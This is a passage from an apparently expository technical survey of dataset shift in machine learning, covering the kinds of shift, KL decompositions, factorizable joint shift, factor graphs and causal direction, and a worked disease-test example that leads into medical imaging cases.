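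Covariate and conditional shift occur together when P(Y|X) gives the same label distribution for two different input distributions. This happens more easily than the reverse, where P(X|Y) gives the same input distribution for two different label distributions, because there are usually far more possible inputs than labels. González and colleagues illustrate the first case with reviews of books and electronics. If half the reviews in each category are positive and the share of book reviews grows, P(X) changes, but P(Y|X) and P(Y) do not. P(X|Y) also changes, because a larger share of the positive reviews are about books.

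Their other illustration, a damaged sensor, fits less well. The damage leaves P(Y) unchanged and changes the readings for each class, but it will usually also change the probability of each label given a reading. With the less sensitive disease test, for example, the probability of disease after a positive result fell from 0.69 to 0.60. When this happens, the damage is a conditional shift but not a covariate shift.

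Finally, concept shift and conditional shift coincide if P(X) and P(Y) stay the same and only the dependence between them changes. Tasche's 2026 paper describes this dependence by the ratio P(x,y)/(P(x)P(y)), which is 1 for every pair if X and Y are independent. In the source, people who are sick and test positive are 0.18/(0.26 × 0.20) ≈ 3.5 times as common as under independence. When their share fell to 0.10 in the earlier example, with both marginals unchanged, the ratio dropped to 1.9.

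Swapping two labels also belongs here if they are equally common. In the disease example they are not, so a swap raises P(Y=1) from 0.2 to 0.8 and is only a concept shift.

### Dividing the size of a shift between the factors

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For the joint distributions of target and source, it is the average of ln w over the target:

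KL(X,Y) = Σ P_t(x,y) ln [P_t(x,y) / P_s(x,y)].

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. KL(X) and KL(Y) compare the source and target marginal distributions of the inputs and labels, respectively. KL(Y|X) compares the two concept distributions at each input and averages the results over the target's inputs. KL(X|Y) compares the class-conditional distributions for each label and averages over the target's labels.

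Because w is a product of two parts, ln w is a sum, and averaging it over the target gives the chain rule:

KL(X,Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y).

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, base statistical tests for each kind of shift on these quantities. For the four targets, the values in nats are:

| Shift | KL(X,Y) | KL(X) | KL(Y\|X) | KL(Y) | KL(X\|Y) |
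|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 0.223 | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.223 | 0 |
| Covariate shift | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0 | 0.069 | 0.062 |
| Concept shift | 0.021 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Conditional shift | 0.062 | 0.010 | 0.052 | 0 | 0.062 |

The factorisation P(Y)P(X|Y) places the whole label shift of 0.223 nats in P(Y), while P(X)P(Y|X) splits it into 0.131 nats for the inputs and 0.092 for the concept distribution. Both accounts are equally accurate, so a statement such as "59% of this shift is covariate shift" is meaningful only relative to a chosen factorisation. Because no term in the chain rule is negative, a pure label shift can move the input distribution no further than the label distribution, so KL(X) ≤ KL(Y).

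Suppose a model reproduces the source's P(Y|X) exactly, and its loss on each case is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. Its average loss in the target then exceeds the lowest possible average by KL(Y|X), which is 0.092 nats under the label shift and zero under the covariate shift.

The rule "predict disease after a positive test" is wrong in 10% of cases both in the source and under the label shift, but in 17% under the covariate shift. The error rate rises because disease status is harder to predict from a positive result than from a negative one, and the clinic now sees more positive results. No other rule based on the test would do better under the covariate shift.

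*An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) uses a similar chain rule for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The paper pools the two domains and measures how much an example (x,y) reveals about which domain it came from. This quantity is the sum of a part for P(X), which the paper calls covariate shift, and a part for P(Y|X), which it calls concept shift. Unlike KL(X,Y), it remains finite when the target contains pairs that never occur in the source.

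Federici and colleagues also prove that the concept part limits how well any single model can fit both domains. Let the model's error in each domain be the KL divergence between the true P(Y|X) and the model's predictions. In the label-shift example, with equal amounts of data from the two domains, the two errors must add up to at least 0.039 nats. A model that fits the source perfectly has an error of 0 in the source and 0.092 nats in the target. Only a model that fits the pooled data can reach the minimum, and it has some error in the source.

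### Factorizable joint shift

Many real changes affect both factors in each product and so have no name in the table of nine combinations. Some of them still have a simple structure. He and colleagues define a factorizable joint shift as one in which the density ratio is a function of the input times a function of the label:

w(x,y) = h(x) g(y).

If g is 1 everywhere, this is a covariate shift, and if h is 1 everywhere, it is a label shift. An example from He and colleagues is predicting people's health from their wealth using hospital data, in which both the sick and the rich are over-represented compared with society as a whole.

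Any factorizable joint shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. Tasche's 2026 paper credits this observation to Dong and colleagues and proves it for labels of any kind. The proof builds an intermediate domain by multiplying the source probability of each pair by g(y) and rescaling so the results sum to 1, which is a label shift because the weights depend on y alone. Multiplying the intermediate probabilities by h(x) and rescaling again is a covariate shift. The two rescaling constants cancel, so the result is exactly the target.

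In the disease example, let the disease first spread to half the population, and then let a clinic select patients so that 80% of them test positive. The first step gives the label-shift table from above, in which the probability of disease is 0.9 after a positive test and 0.1 after a negative one. The second step keeps these probabilities and changes how often each result occurs:

| | Sick, positive | Healthy, positive | Sick, negative | Healthy, negative |
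|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| After the label shift | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| After the covariate shift | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| w, from source to final target | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

All four factors now differ from the source. The values of w still factorise, with h equal to 2 for a positive test and 0.5 for a negative one, and g equal to 2 for the sick and 0.5 for the healthy. Reversing the order of the steps, with a covariate shift to 58% positive tests followed by a label shift, leads to the same target through a different intermediate domain.

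The two functions are unique only up to a constant, since doubling h and halving g gives the same w. As Tasche explains, g describes the change in P(Y|X). It is four times as large for the sick as for the healthy, so the odds of disease given the test result are four times as high as before, whether the test is positive or negative. The class frequencies have changed more than g alone would suggest, because the clinic's selection also favours the sick. The odds of disease in the population have risen from 0.25 to 2.85, a factor of more than 11.

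He et al. describe the assumption as statistical independence between the bias in the inputs and the bias in the labels. Tasche objected in 2022 that it has little to do with independence and suggested the name "scaled density ratios", because the ratio between the input distributions of any two classes changes only by a constant factor. In a two-by-two table, the odds ratio therefore stays the same. This is the product of the sick-positive and healthy-negative entries divided by the product of the other two. It is 81 in the source and stays at 81 after the label shift, the covariate shift and the two combined. The concept shift in the earlier table lowers it to 36 and the conditional shift lowers it to 13.5, so neither is factorizable.

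He and colleagues tested the idea on simulated wealth and health data and measured each model's average loss in the target (lower is better). A model trained on the hospital data without correction scored 0.765, a correction for covariate shift 0.771 and a correction for label shift 0.773. Their method, which estimates h and g together, scored 0.626, close to the 0.600 of a model trained on the target itself. To stop the method from attributing the whole shift to the inputs, they allowed h only a small number of values. This restriction favoured their method in the simulation, where the true h had just two values, one for the rich and one for the poor.

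Without target labels, some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, because different pairs of h and g can produce the same input distribution. Suppose a clinic knows the source table and sees that 80% of its tests are now positive. A pure covariate shift implies that 56% of its patients are sick, a pure label shift implies 87.5%, and the combination above implies 74%. All three match the 80% positive rate exactly, so the test results alone can't distinguish between them.

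## What a factor graph shows about a shift, and whether it shows causal direction

To estimate from test results alone how many of its patients are sick, a clinic has to assume which factors have changed. Researchers often record this assumption in a diagram called a factor graph. Inferring the direction of causation takes knowledge that the diagram does not contain, though some researchers read the direction from it anyway.

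### Circles and squares

A factor graph has a circle for each variable and a square for each factor, with a line from each square to every variable its factor depends on. The joint distribution is the product of all the factors, rescaled if necessary so that the probabilities sum to 1. Frey (2003), in *Extending Factor Graphs so as to Unify Directed and Undirected Graphical Models*, mentions error-correcting codes as one use, because the joint distribution there is a product of a very large number of functions.

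With one input and one label, the two factorisations give two short chains:

■ P(X) — ○ X — ■ P(Y|X) — ○ Y

■ P(Y) — ○ Y — ■ P(X|Y) — ○ X

In each chain, one square connects to a single variable and the other connects to both. In the disease example, the square P(Y) holds 0.2 and 0.8. The square P(X|Y) holds the test's 90% sensitivity, its 10% false alarm rate, and the matching probabilities of a negative result.

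### The four shift graphs

Akrout and colleagues draw one graph for each of the four shifts. In each, a different square changes between source and target:

| Shift | Factorisation | Square that differs |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(Y\|X)P(X) | P(X), on X alone |
| Concept shift | P(Y\|X)P(X) | P(Y\|X), between X and Y |
| Label shift | P(X\|Y)P(Y) | P(Y), on Y alone |
| Conditional shift | P(X\|Y)P(Y) | P(X\|Y), between X and Y |

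The factor graphs use only two chains, each for two shifts. If a reader assumes the other square in the chain is the same in both domains, the graph shows a pure shift, although Akrout and colleagues define the shifts in the weak sense.

The number of squares that change also depends on the chosen chain. The spread of the disease, for example, changes one square in the second chain but both in the first. Someone who wants to describe a shift by changing only one square therefore has a reason to prefer one chain over the other, whatever the causal direction.

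### The argument from conditioning to causation

Akrout and colleagues accept that P(X|Y)P(Y) and P(Y|X)P(X) are mathematically equivalent, but argue that the first captures causation from Y to X and the second causation from X to Y. Their reason is that P(X|Y) cannot be determined until someone has observed a particular value of Y, and they apply the same reasoning to P(Y|X).

P(X|Y) is undetermined only in the sense that we need a value of Y to pick an entry from it, 0.9 for a sick patient or 0.1 for a healthy one. The full table of probabilities follows from the joint distribution before anyone examines a patient. Similarly, we need a test result to choose between 0.69 and 0.03 in P(Y|X). We need such a value for every conditional distribution, so this need cannot show which variable is the cause.

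The argument also assumes that people learn about causes before effects. A doctor usually sees the test result first and infers the disease from it. A researcher checking the test's accuracy may instead recruit people whose disease status is known and then test them. The disease causes the result in both cases, and the two may be studying the same population, with the same joint distribution.

The argument also can't single out one causal direction, because every joint distribution can be factorised as either P(Y|X)P(X) or P(X|Y)P(Y). Moreno-Torres and colleagues avoid this problem by using P(X|Y)P(Y) only when Y is already known to cause X.

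Akrout and colleagues also write that researchers often hold P(X|Y) fixed to ensure that Y causes X in the same way in both domains. But P(X|Y) can change even when the causal process does not. When the clinic selected patients by test result, P(X|Y) changed, although the disease affected the test as before.

### Lines without arrows

The graphs do not strengthen the argument, because an ordinary factor graph has no arrows. Frey notes that one cannot tell from such a graph which squares are conditional distributions. The second chain requires only that the joint distribution have the form f(y)g(x,y). The two factors could be P(Y) and P(X|Y), but they could also be 1 and the whole joint distribution. Any joint distribution of X and Y therefore fits either chain.

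Multiplying the two squares leaves a single square between X and Y. In the disease example, its values are 0.18, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.72, whichever chain one started from. A third factorisation has one square for P(X), one for P(Y), and one between X and Y for the ratio P(x,y)/(P(x)P(y)), which measures their dependence. Nothing in that graph marks either variable as a possible cause.

A factor graph can still be read causally by convention. Frey converts a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead from "parent" variables to "child" variables, into a factor graph by giving each variable one square that connects it to its parents. A variable without parents gets a square to itself. If the parents are direct causes and whoever drew the graph followed this method, then in a two-variable chain the variable with a square to itself is the cause. The justification for this reading has to come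 from outside the data, for example from knowing that a disease produces a test result.

Even the arrows of a Bayesian network need justification before they are read as causal. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) points out that a graphical model becomes causal when people interpret its edges as cause and effect.

### Why the direction matters

The joint distribution is enough for predicting one variable from the other, as long as nobody interferes. Causal direction matters when someone intervenes, which means setting a variable to a chosen value and cutting off its usual influences. Suppose that either the disease causes the test result or the result somehow causes the disease, with no hidden common cause. The same source table then gives different predictions:

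| Intervention | If Y causes X | If X causes Y |
|---|---|---|
| Make every test positive | 20% are sick | 69% are sick |
| Give everyone the disease | 90% test positive | 26% test positive |

Luttermann, Hartwig and colleagues (2024), in *Lifted Causal Inference in Relational Domains*, add arrows to a factor graph of a company's training programmes, its employees' competence and its revenue. The arrows leave the joint distribution unchanged but make it possible to compute the effects of interventions.

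*Estimating Causal Effects in Partially Directed Parametric Causal Factor Graphs* (Luttermann, Braun and colleagues, 2024) deals with graphs in which the direction of some edges is unknown. In one example, a company is considering an expensive course for an employee, Alice, but the graph doesn't show whether competence affects revenue or revenue affects competence. The course may pay off if competence affects revenue, but making Alice more competent will not raise revenue if the effect runs the other way, perhaps because rich companies can hire better people. The paper's algorithm gives a single answer if the graph identifies all the direct causes of the variable the company wants to change. Otherwise, it lists the possible answers.

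Winn's *Causality with Gates* (2012) tested whether a program could infer causal direction from data. In the simulation, A caused B. B copied A's value, 0 or 1, but flipped it with probability q. The program was given q and started with equal probabilities for "A causes B" and "B causes A". Without interventions, the probability of the correct answer stayed at exactly 0.5. When Winn instead set B by a coin flip, this probability rose with the number of observations and fell with the amount of noise. Without noise, a single such observation in which A and B differed ruled out "B causes A".

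The value is exactly 0.5 because the cause was equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the noise was the same in both directions. The problem remains without this symmetry, because if any distributions are allowed, either direction can produce every joint distribution of A and B. Methods that infer direction from observations of two variables therefore need a further assumption, such as that the mechanism is independent of the distribution of the cause.

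Winn represented interventions with "gates", which switch squares on or off. An intervention on B switches off the square that connects B to its cause and switches on another that sets B's value. Winn proved that this notation reproduces the three rules of do-calculus, Judea Pearl's system for reasoning about interventions, and concluded that ordinary probability is enough for causal reasoning.

Pearl has argued that causal questions need a vocabulary beyond statistics, and the statistician Andrew Gelman disagrees. *Position* (2025) takes up their dispute and argues, like Winn, that probabilistic modelling is enough. The disagreement matters little here, since Winn's model includes a variable, absent from the joint distribution of X and Y, that records whether someone intervened.

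### Adding arrows to a factor graph

Frey's directed factor graphs put arrows on the lines. An arrow leads from each parent to the square and from the square to the child:

■ P(Y) → ○ Y → ■ P(X|Y) → ○ X

The arrows in this chain mean that the values in the second square, g(x,y), must sum to 1 over all inputs x for each label y. Summing f(y)g(x,y) over x then gives f(y), so the first square must be P(Y) and the second P(X|Y). This removes the ambiguity of the graph without arrows. But the reversed chain, with P(X) and P(Y|X), fits the same joint distribution equally well, so the arrows show only which variable is conditioned on which.

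Frey recommends arrows where the causal relationships are known and plain lines elsewhere, and both can appear in the same graph. In a graph of a magnetic disk, for example, plain lines might represent the gradual deterioration of the stored data, while arrows might represent the errors the read/write head introduces.

With a third variable, the direction of an arrow can have observable consequences. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, Dawid (2014) compares graphs with two and three variables. A → B and A ← B are equivalent because neither implies any independence. A → B → C implies that A and C are independent given B, whereas A → B ← C implies that they are independent when B is unknown. In a distribution shift, the domain can serve as the third variable.

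### Graphs that include the domain

In their 2013 paper, Zhang and colleagues add a variable for the domain, with an arrow to each variable whose distribution, given its parents in the graph, changes. They draw label shift as domain → Y → X and conditional shift as domain → X ← Y. If both P(Y) and P(X|Y) change, the domain has arrows to both variables. The same notation covers the other two pure shifts:

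| Pure shift | Graph | What the graph implies |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | domain → X → Y | Y is independent of the domain given X |
| Concept shift | domain → Y ← X | X is independent of the domain |
| Label shift | domain → Y → X | X is independent of the domain given Y |
| Conditional shift | domain → X ← Y | Y is independent of the domain |

Each independence statement means that the other factor stays the same across domains. Under covariate shift, for example, P(Y|X) is equal in source and target. Labelled data from both domains can therefore test these graphs, whereas data on X and Y from a single domain cannot distinguish between the two-variable chains.

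The arrow between X and Y still need not point in the causal direction. The appendix of *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) gives the example of patients who go to different clinics depending on how severe their symptoms are. The disease Y causes the symptoms X, but the clinics differ in P(X) and agree in P(Y|X), so the graph is domain → X → Y, with the causal arrow between disease and symptoms reversed. According to the appendix, the graph is adequate for adapting a model to a new domain despite this inconsistency, and it can be learned from data on several domains.

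In the appendix's other example, X and Y do not affect each other but share a hidden cause. The process that produces X changes between domains, while P(Y) stays the same. The resulting graph, domain → X ← Y, has an arrow from Y to X even though Y has no effect on X.

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* describes the choice between a change in P(X) and a change in P(Y) as mostly a matter of the assumed causal direction. The clinic example is an exception, because selection by symptoms changes P(X) and preserves P(Y|X) even though Y is the cause. Zhang and colleagues use background knowledge about causes to decide which kind of shift is plausible, which is safer than inferring the causal direction from the shift.

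Dawid gives arrows a causal meaning by adding a similar variable, which records whether X took its value naturally or through an intervention. The graph intervention → X → Y implies that the distribution of Y given X is the same in both cases, so one can predict the effect of setting X from observational data. The graph intervention → X ← Y implies that intervening on X has no effect on Y. Dawid warns that purely observational data cannot justify such a graph, because the graph relates what happens with an intervention to what happens without one. Comparing two hospitals may not justify it either, since the hospitals may admit different kinds of patients.

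Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, build a selection diagram from a causal graph that both populations share, adding a square that points to each variable whose mechanism may differ between them. A variable without a square is assumed to have the same mechanism in both populations. These squares do not represent factors, as squares in a factor graph do.

Their main example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. Let z be an age group, and let do(x) mean that everyone receives treatment x. If the cities differ only in age, and people of the same age respond alike, the distribution of outcomes in New York is

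P_t(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_s(y | do(x), z) P_t(z).

This takes the trial result for each age group and reweights it by New York's age distribution. Suppose instead that z is language skill, which has no effect on treatment or outcome but is related to age, and that age was not recorded. If the cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn languages younger, the Los Angeles result applies without reweighting. P(z) differs between the cities in both cases, and we cannot tell the cases apart from data on x, y and z alone. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result carries over is a causal rather than a statistical question.

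Despite their name, Pearl and Bareinboim's selection diagrams do not represent differences caused by how a sample is selected, so they do not cover the clinic that admits patients by test result.

Both kinds of notation are still used. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) keeps the square selection nodes, and *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) uses arrows from "shift variables". In an example about diagnosing lung cancer, the second paper draws an arrow from the screening policy to weight loss. If the cancer also has an arrow to weight loss because it causes it, these arrows have the same form as Zhang and colleagues' graph for conditional shift.

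### Interventions that act on factors

*Intervention Generalization* (Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues, 2023) uses factor graphs without arrows and connects interventions to the squares, which represent factors. The paper considers systems such as cells, where variables influence each other in feedback loops and one intervention may affect several variables at once, so it can be hard to say which variable is the parent and which is the child. Its interventional factor models require specifying only which interventions change which factors.

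This is enough to predict some combinations of changes that nobody has observed. In the disease example, suppose that one place has seen the disease spread to half the population and another has the new variant that lowers the test's sensitivity to 60%. What would happen in a place with both? If the spread changes only the square P(Y) and the variant changes only P(X|Y), one can multiply the two observed tables entry by entry and divide by the source:

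| | Sick, positive | Healthy, positive | Sick, negative | Healthy, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Spread only | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Variant only | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Both (predicted) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

For the sick who test positive, the calculation is 0.45 × 0.12 / 0.18 = 0.30. A direct calculation gives the same result, since half the population is sick and the test detects 60% of sick people. In general, the results need rescaling to sum to 1, but here they already do.

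Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues give a similar example with three interventions, each either on or off. One factor depends on the first and second interventions, and another on the second and third. Data from six of the eight possible combinations are enough to work out the other two. This could save a laboratory from testing every combination of gene knockouts.

The calculation assumes that the two changes act on separate factors. This assumption may come from knowledge of the system or from earlier experiments, and labelled data from a place with both changes would test it directly. The calculation can be done without knowing whether the disease causes the test result or the reverse.

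*Amortized Bayesian Causal Discovery of Extended Factor Graphs* (2026) also connects interventions to factors, but keeps the arrows between factors and variables. It assumes that interventions affect the variables through a small number of factors.

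## Causal direction and which factor is likely to change

Any joint distribution can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y), so causal direction matters for a shift only if it affects which factors tend to change. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argue in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that it does. They expect P(X) and P(Y|X) to change separately in causal problems, where the input X causes the label Y, and P(Y) and P(X|Y) to change separately in anticausal problems, where Y causes X.

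### Independence of cause and mechanism

Schölkopf and colleagues start from a cause C, an effect E and the mechanism P(E|C), the process that produces the effect from the cause. They assume that P(C) and P(E|C) contain no information about each other, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. C and E can still be strongly dependent. A disease affects the result of a test for it, but knowing how common the disease is doesn't help predict how sensitive the test is. Another of their examples is splicing, a step in which cells cut and rejoin copies of genes. The basic machinery may be the same across species whose gene sequences differ, so a model that predicts splicing from the sequence could carry over between species.

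*Causal Inference* (2025) derives the principle from two common modelling assumptions: the random influences on different variables are independent, and each mechanism stays the same when others change. The second assumption contains most of the principle, so the derivation gives little extra reason to believe it.

In a causal problem, P(X) is the distribution of the cause and P(Y|X) is the mechanism. A change in P(X) alone is a covariate shift, and a change in P(Y|X) alone is a concept shift. In an anticausal problem, a change in the distribution of the cause alone is a label shift, and a change in the mechanism alone is a conditional shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues pair shifts with causal directions in the same way. The independence of the two factors makes it plausible that only one changes at a time.

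In the non-causal factorisation, both factors usually change together. When the disease spread in the earlier example, the share of positive tests and the probability of disease after a positive test both rose, because both depend on how common the disease is. In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) prove that a change in either P(C) or P(E|C) alone changes both P(E) and P(C|E), barring exact coincidences. The earlier example with diseases A and B was such a coincidence, because the label distribution changed but the share of positive tests did not.

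When P(X) changes in a causal problem, Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that P(Y|X) has stayed the same. Independence doesn't justify this conclusion, because it only implies that a change in P(X) doesn't make a change in P(Y|X) any more or less likely. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) makes this explicit by giving each mechanism its own probability of changing between domains. Suppose the frequency of a disease differs between half of all pairs of hospitals, and the accuracy of its test differs between a tenth of them. If these differences are independent, 45% of pairs have a pure label shift, 5% a pure conditional shift and 5% both changes. Label shift is the natural assumption here because the test is usually stable. If tests varied as often as disease rates, the two pure shifts would be equally common.

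### Unlabelled inputs as a test of the principle

The principle also predicts when semi-supervised learning, which adds many unlabelled inputs to a small labelled training set, can help. Unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of P(X), but a classifier needs P(Y|X). The two are independent in a causal problem, so the extra inputs should not help there, though they may in an anticausal problem. For example, if each disease produces its own cluster of symptoms, a learner can find the clusters from unlabelled patients and needs only a few labelled ones to match each cluster to a disease. This prediction concerns a single domain, so testing it checks the assumption behind the claims about shifts, not the claims themselves.

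Schölkopf and colleagues checked it against results published in a book edited by Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006) and in papers by Guo and colleagues (2010) and Brefeld and colleagues (2006). They sorted the data sets by causal direction, counting one as anticausal or confounded if at least one input was an effect of the label or shared a hidden cause with it.

| Published results | Causal data sets | Anticausal or confounded data sets |
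|---|---|---|
| Chapelle and colleagues: 11 methods, 8 classification data sets | No significant gain on the only one | Gains on most |
| Guo and colleagues: self-training, 26 classification data sets | No significant gain on 3 | Gains on several |
| Brefeld and colleagues: 31 data sets with numerical labels | Usually little gain on 9 (p = 0.65) | Gains on all 7 (p = 0.016) |

In self-training, a program labels the unlabelled cases itself and then retrains on them. The pattern fits the prediction, but there were few causal data sets, and Schölkopf and colleagues call their sorting of the classification data sets subjective. The third collection is the most convincing because they sorted it before analysing it. With only seven data sets, their two-sided test could not give a p-value below 0.016. The high p-value for the nine causal data sets does not show that unlabelled inputs were useless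 there.

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to language. The researchers treat summarisation as causal, because someone reads an article and then writes the summary. They treat predicting the sentiment of a review as anticausal, because the reviewer's opinion came first and shaped the text. In published results, semi-supervised learning improved performance by an average of 0.04 points on 55 causal tasks and 1.70 points on 50 anticausal ones (p = 0.011). The causal results had a standard deviation of 4.23 points, so unlabelled text may still have affected individual tasks even though the average was near zero. Jin and colleagues also warn that selection bias and unequal research effort may have exaggerated the gap.

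They then ran an experiment in which they controlled the causal direction. They encrypted English sentences by replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and added random noise to the text they chose as the effect. Without the noise, the two texts would be symmetric, because applying the cipher twice restores the original. They scored the models with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text.

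| Cause → effect | Task | BLEU with labelled data only | Gain from unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → cipher | Causal | 19.20 | 1.84 |
| English → cipher | Anticausal | 7.75 | 38.02 |
| Cipher → English | Causal | 17.08 | 4.05 |
| Cipher → English | Anticausal | 7.97 | 38.01 |

The difference is large, but part of it may come from the training method. The models learned by removing noise from unlabelled text, which is close to what an anticausal model has to do in this experiment.

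Jin and colleagues also tested independence more directly, using a definition by Janzing and Schölkopf (2010). Under this definition, a cause C and the mechanism that produces its effect E are independent if the shortest description of the joint distribution is as long as the shortest descriptions of P(C) and P(E|C) combined. Separate descriptions of P(E) and P(C|E) may be longer because they can repeat shared information. No program can compute these shortest lengths in general, so Jin and colleagues measured how many kilobits language and translation models needed to compress sets of original texts and their translations.

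| Original → translation | Original first | Translation first |
|---|---|---|
| English → Spanish | 2,080 | 2,427 |
| Spanish → English | 3,403 | 3,590 |
| English → French | 524 | 590 |
| French → English | 759 | 703 |
| Spanish → French | 759 | 811 |
| French → Spanish | 721 | 761 |

Compressing the original text before its translation took fewer bits in five of the six sets. For English and Spanish, and for Spanish and French, this held in both directions of translation, as the principle predicts. For English and French, compressing the English text first took fewer bits whichever text was the original, so the languages themselves may have mattered more than the direction of translation.

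In their last comparison, Jin and colleagues looked at methods that adapt a source model using a small amount of labelled target data. On average, these methods beat an unadapted model by 5.18 points on 22 causal tasks and 1.26 points on 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023). They expected a larger gain on causal tasks because P(Y|X) should be more stable there. But if P(Y|X) is stable, an unadapted model may already do well, leaving little to gain, so this result is weaker support than the others.

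Geiger and Kern (2025), in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*, examine why unlabelled causes should not help. Let θ describe the distribution of the cause and ψ the mechanism. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a probability distribution over possible values of θ and ψ, and updates it on labelled data D and unlabelled causes U. If the prior treats θ and ψ as independent, the updated distribution is

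p(θ, ψ | D, U) = p(θ | D, U) p(ψ | D).

The unlabelled causes U appear only in the part about θ, so they carry no direct information about the mechanism. If the prior links θ and ψ, they can still change beliefs about the mechanism, but only through what they reveal about θ. In one example, the effect is the cause plus noise, where the cause has mean θ and the noise has mean ψ. The prior gives θ and ψ each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.75 between them. A learner who finds out from unlabelled causes that θ = 1 will then expect ψ to be 0.75 without having seen any effects, solely because of the correlation in the prior.

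In simulations where the true θ and ψ were independent, a correlated prior slowed learning, and adding unlabelled causes slowed it further. With an independent prior, unlabelled causes made no difference. Geiger and Kern add that unlabelled causes may still help in practice, for example by letting a neural network learn a better representation of its inputs. Gains from semi-supervised learning on a causal task therefore do not refute the principle.

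### Labels from nature and labels from annotators

Applying the principle requires knowing how the labels were produced. Schölkopf and colleagues treat the recognition of handwritten digits as anticausal, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. That is right if the label records the intention, but if an annotator labels digits on old envelopes by reading them, the image causes the label.

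For ambiguous digits, the type of shift can depend on whether the label records the writer's intention or an annotator's reading. Suppose that half of the scrawls that could be a 1 or a 7 are meant as 7s, and that 7s then become more common. A larger share of these scrawls will now be meant as 7s, so if the label is the writer's intention, P(Y|X) changes and this is a label shift. An annotator who sees each scrawl in isolation will still read it the same way, so for the annotator's labels P(Y|X) stays the same and this is a covariate shift.

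Many language tasks have the same ambiguity. Jin and colleagues give the example of SQuAD, a dataset whose annotators read a passage and then wrote a question about it. The answer came first, so predicting it from the question is anticausal. In the Natural Questions dataset, people typed the questions into a search engine before anyone supplied the answers, so the same task is causal. Developers often combine such datasets without considering causal direction.

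Lange and Kording (2025) report in *Causality in the human niche* that machine-learning researchers do not agree on whether categories cause data or data cause categories. They suggest this may be because the relation between a concept such as "bicycle" and a property such as having wheels is not causal at all. Even so, the process that attached the label to a particular picture usually has a causal direction, and that is the direction that matters for a shift in the data.

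For medical images, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, offer a practical test, which is to ask whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Predicting a radiologist's outline of a tumour is a causal problem because the edit could have changed the outline. A biopsy result would have stayed the same, so predicting it from a photograph of the skin is anticausal. Predicting a dermatologist's verdict on the same photograph ("benign", "suspicious" or "malignant") is causal.

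Radiology reports are harder to classify because a radiologist may base their conclusions on blood tests as well as the image. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives predicting labels from medical images as an example of a causal problem. This fits labels made by outlining or visually judging the image, but not labels from biopsies.

### Five shifts in medical imaging

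Castro and colleagues apply the principle to medical imaging by adding a third variable, Z, for the patient's true anatomy, which the image X records imperfectly. If an annotator reads the label from the image, the causal order is Z → X → Y. If the label is a disease, the order is Y → Z → X. This gives two factorisations:

P(X,Y,Z) = P(Z) P(X|Z) P(Y|X) in causal problems,

P(X,Y,Z) = P(Y) P(Z|Y) P(X|Z) in anticausal problems.

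They name a shift for each factor:

| Shift | Factor that changes | Example | Effect on X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | P(Z), causal problems | Patients differ in age or diet | Covariate shift |
| Annotation shift | P(Y\|X), causal problems | Hospitals use different grading scales | Concept shift |
| Prevalence shift | P(Y), anticausal problems | A study recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people | Label shift |
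| Manifestation shift | P(Z\|Y), anticausal problems | A disease affects the anatomy differently | Conditional shift |
| Acquisition shift | P(X\|Z), either kind | Hospitals use different scanners | Covariate shift in causal problems, conditional shift in anticausal ones |

Castro and colleagues match the first four to the standard shifts and treat acquisition shift as a separate type. Its effect on X and Y follows from the factorisations. In a causal problem, a new scanner changes P(X) but not how an annotator labels a given image. In an anticausal problem, it changes the images of sick and healthy patients, and therefore P(X|Y), but not the frequency of the disease.

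*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanner differences under covariate shift without making this distinction. That classification would usually be wrong for a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. If a new scanner produces more faint shadows in healthy tissue, a faint shadow becomes weaker evidence of disease, so P(Y|X) changes.

More than one of these factors can change at once. In one of Castro and colleagues' examples, researchers train a model to outline brain tumours using high-resolution scans of mostly older patients, and a clinic then uses it on images of patients of other ages taken with an ordinary scanner. This combines a population shift with an acquisition shift. Both affect the image before the radiologist sees it, so together they are still a covariate shift. But if the radiologists knew each patient's diagnosis and used it to draw the outlines, a different mix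 of tumour types could also change P(Y|X).

### Mixed inputs, hidden common causes and selection

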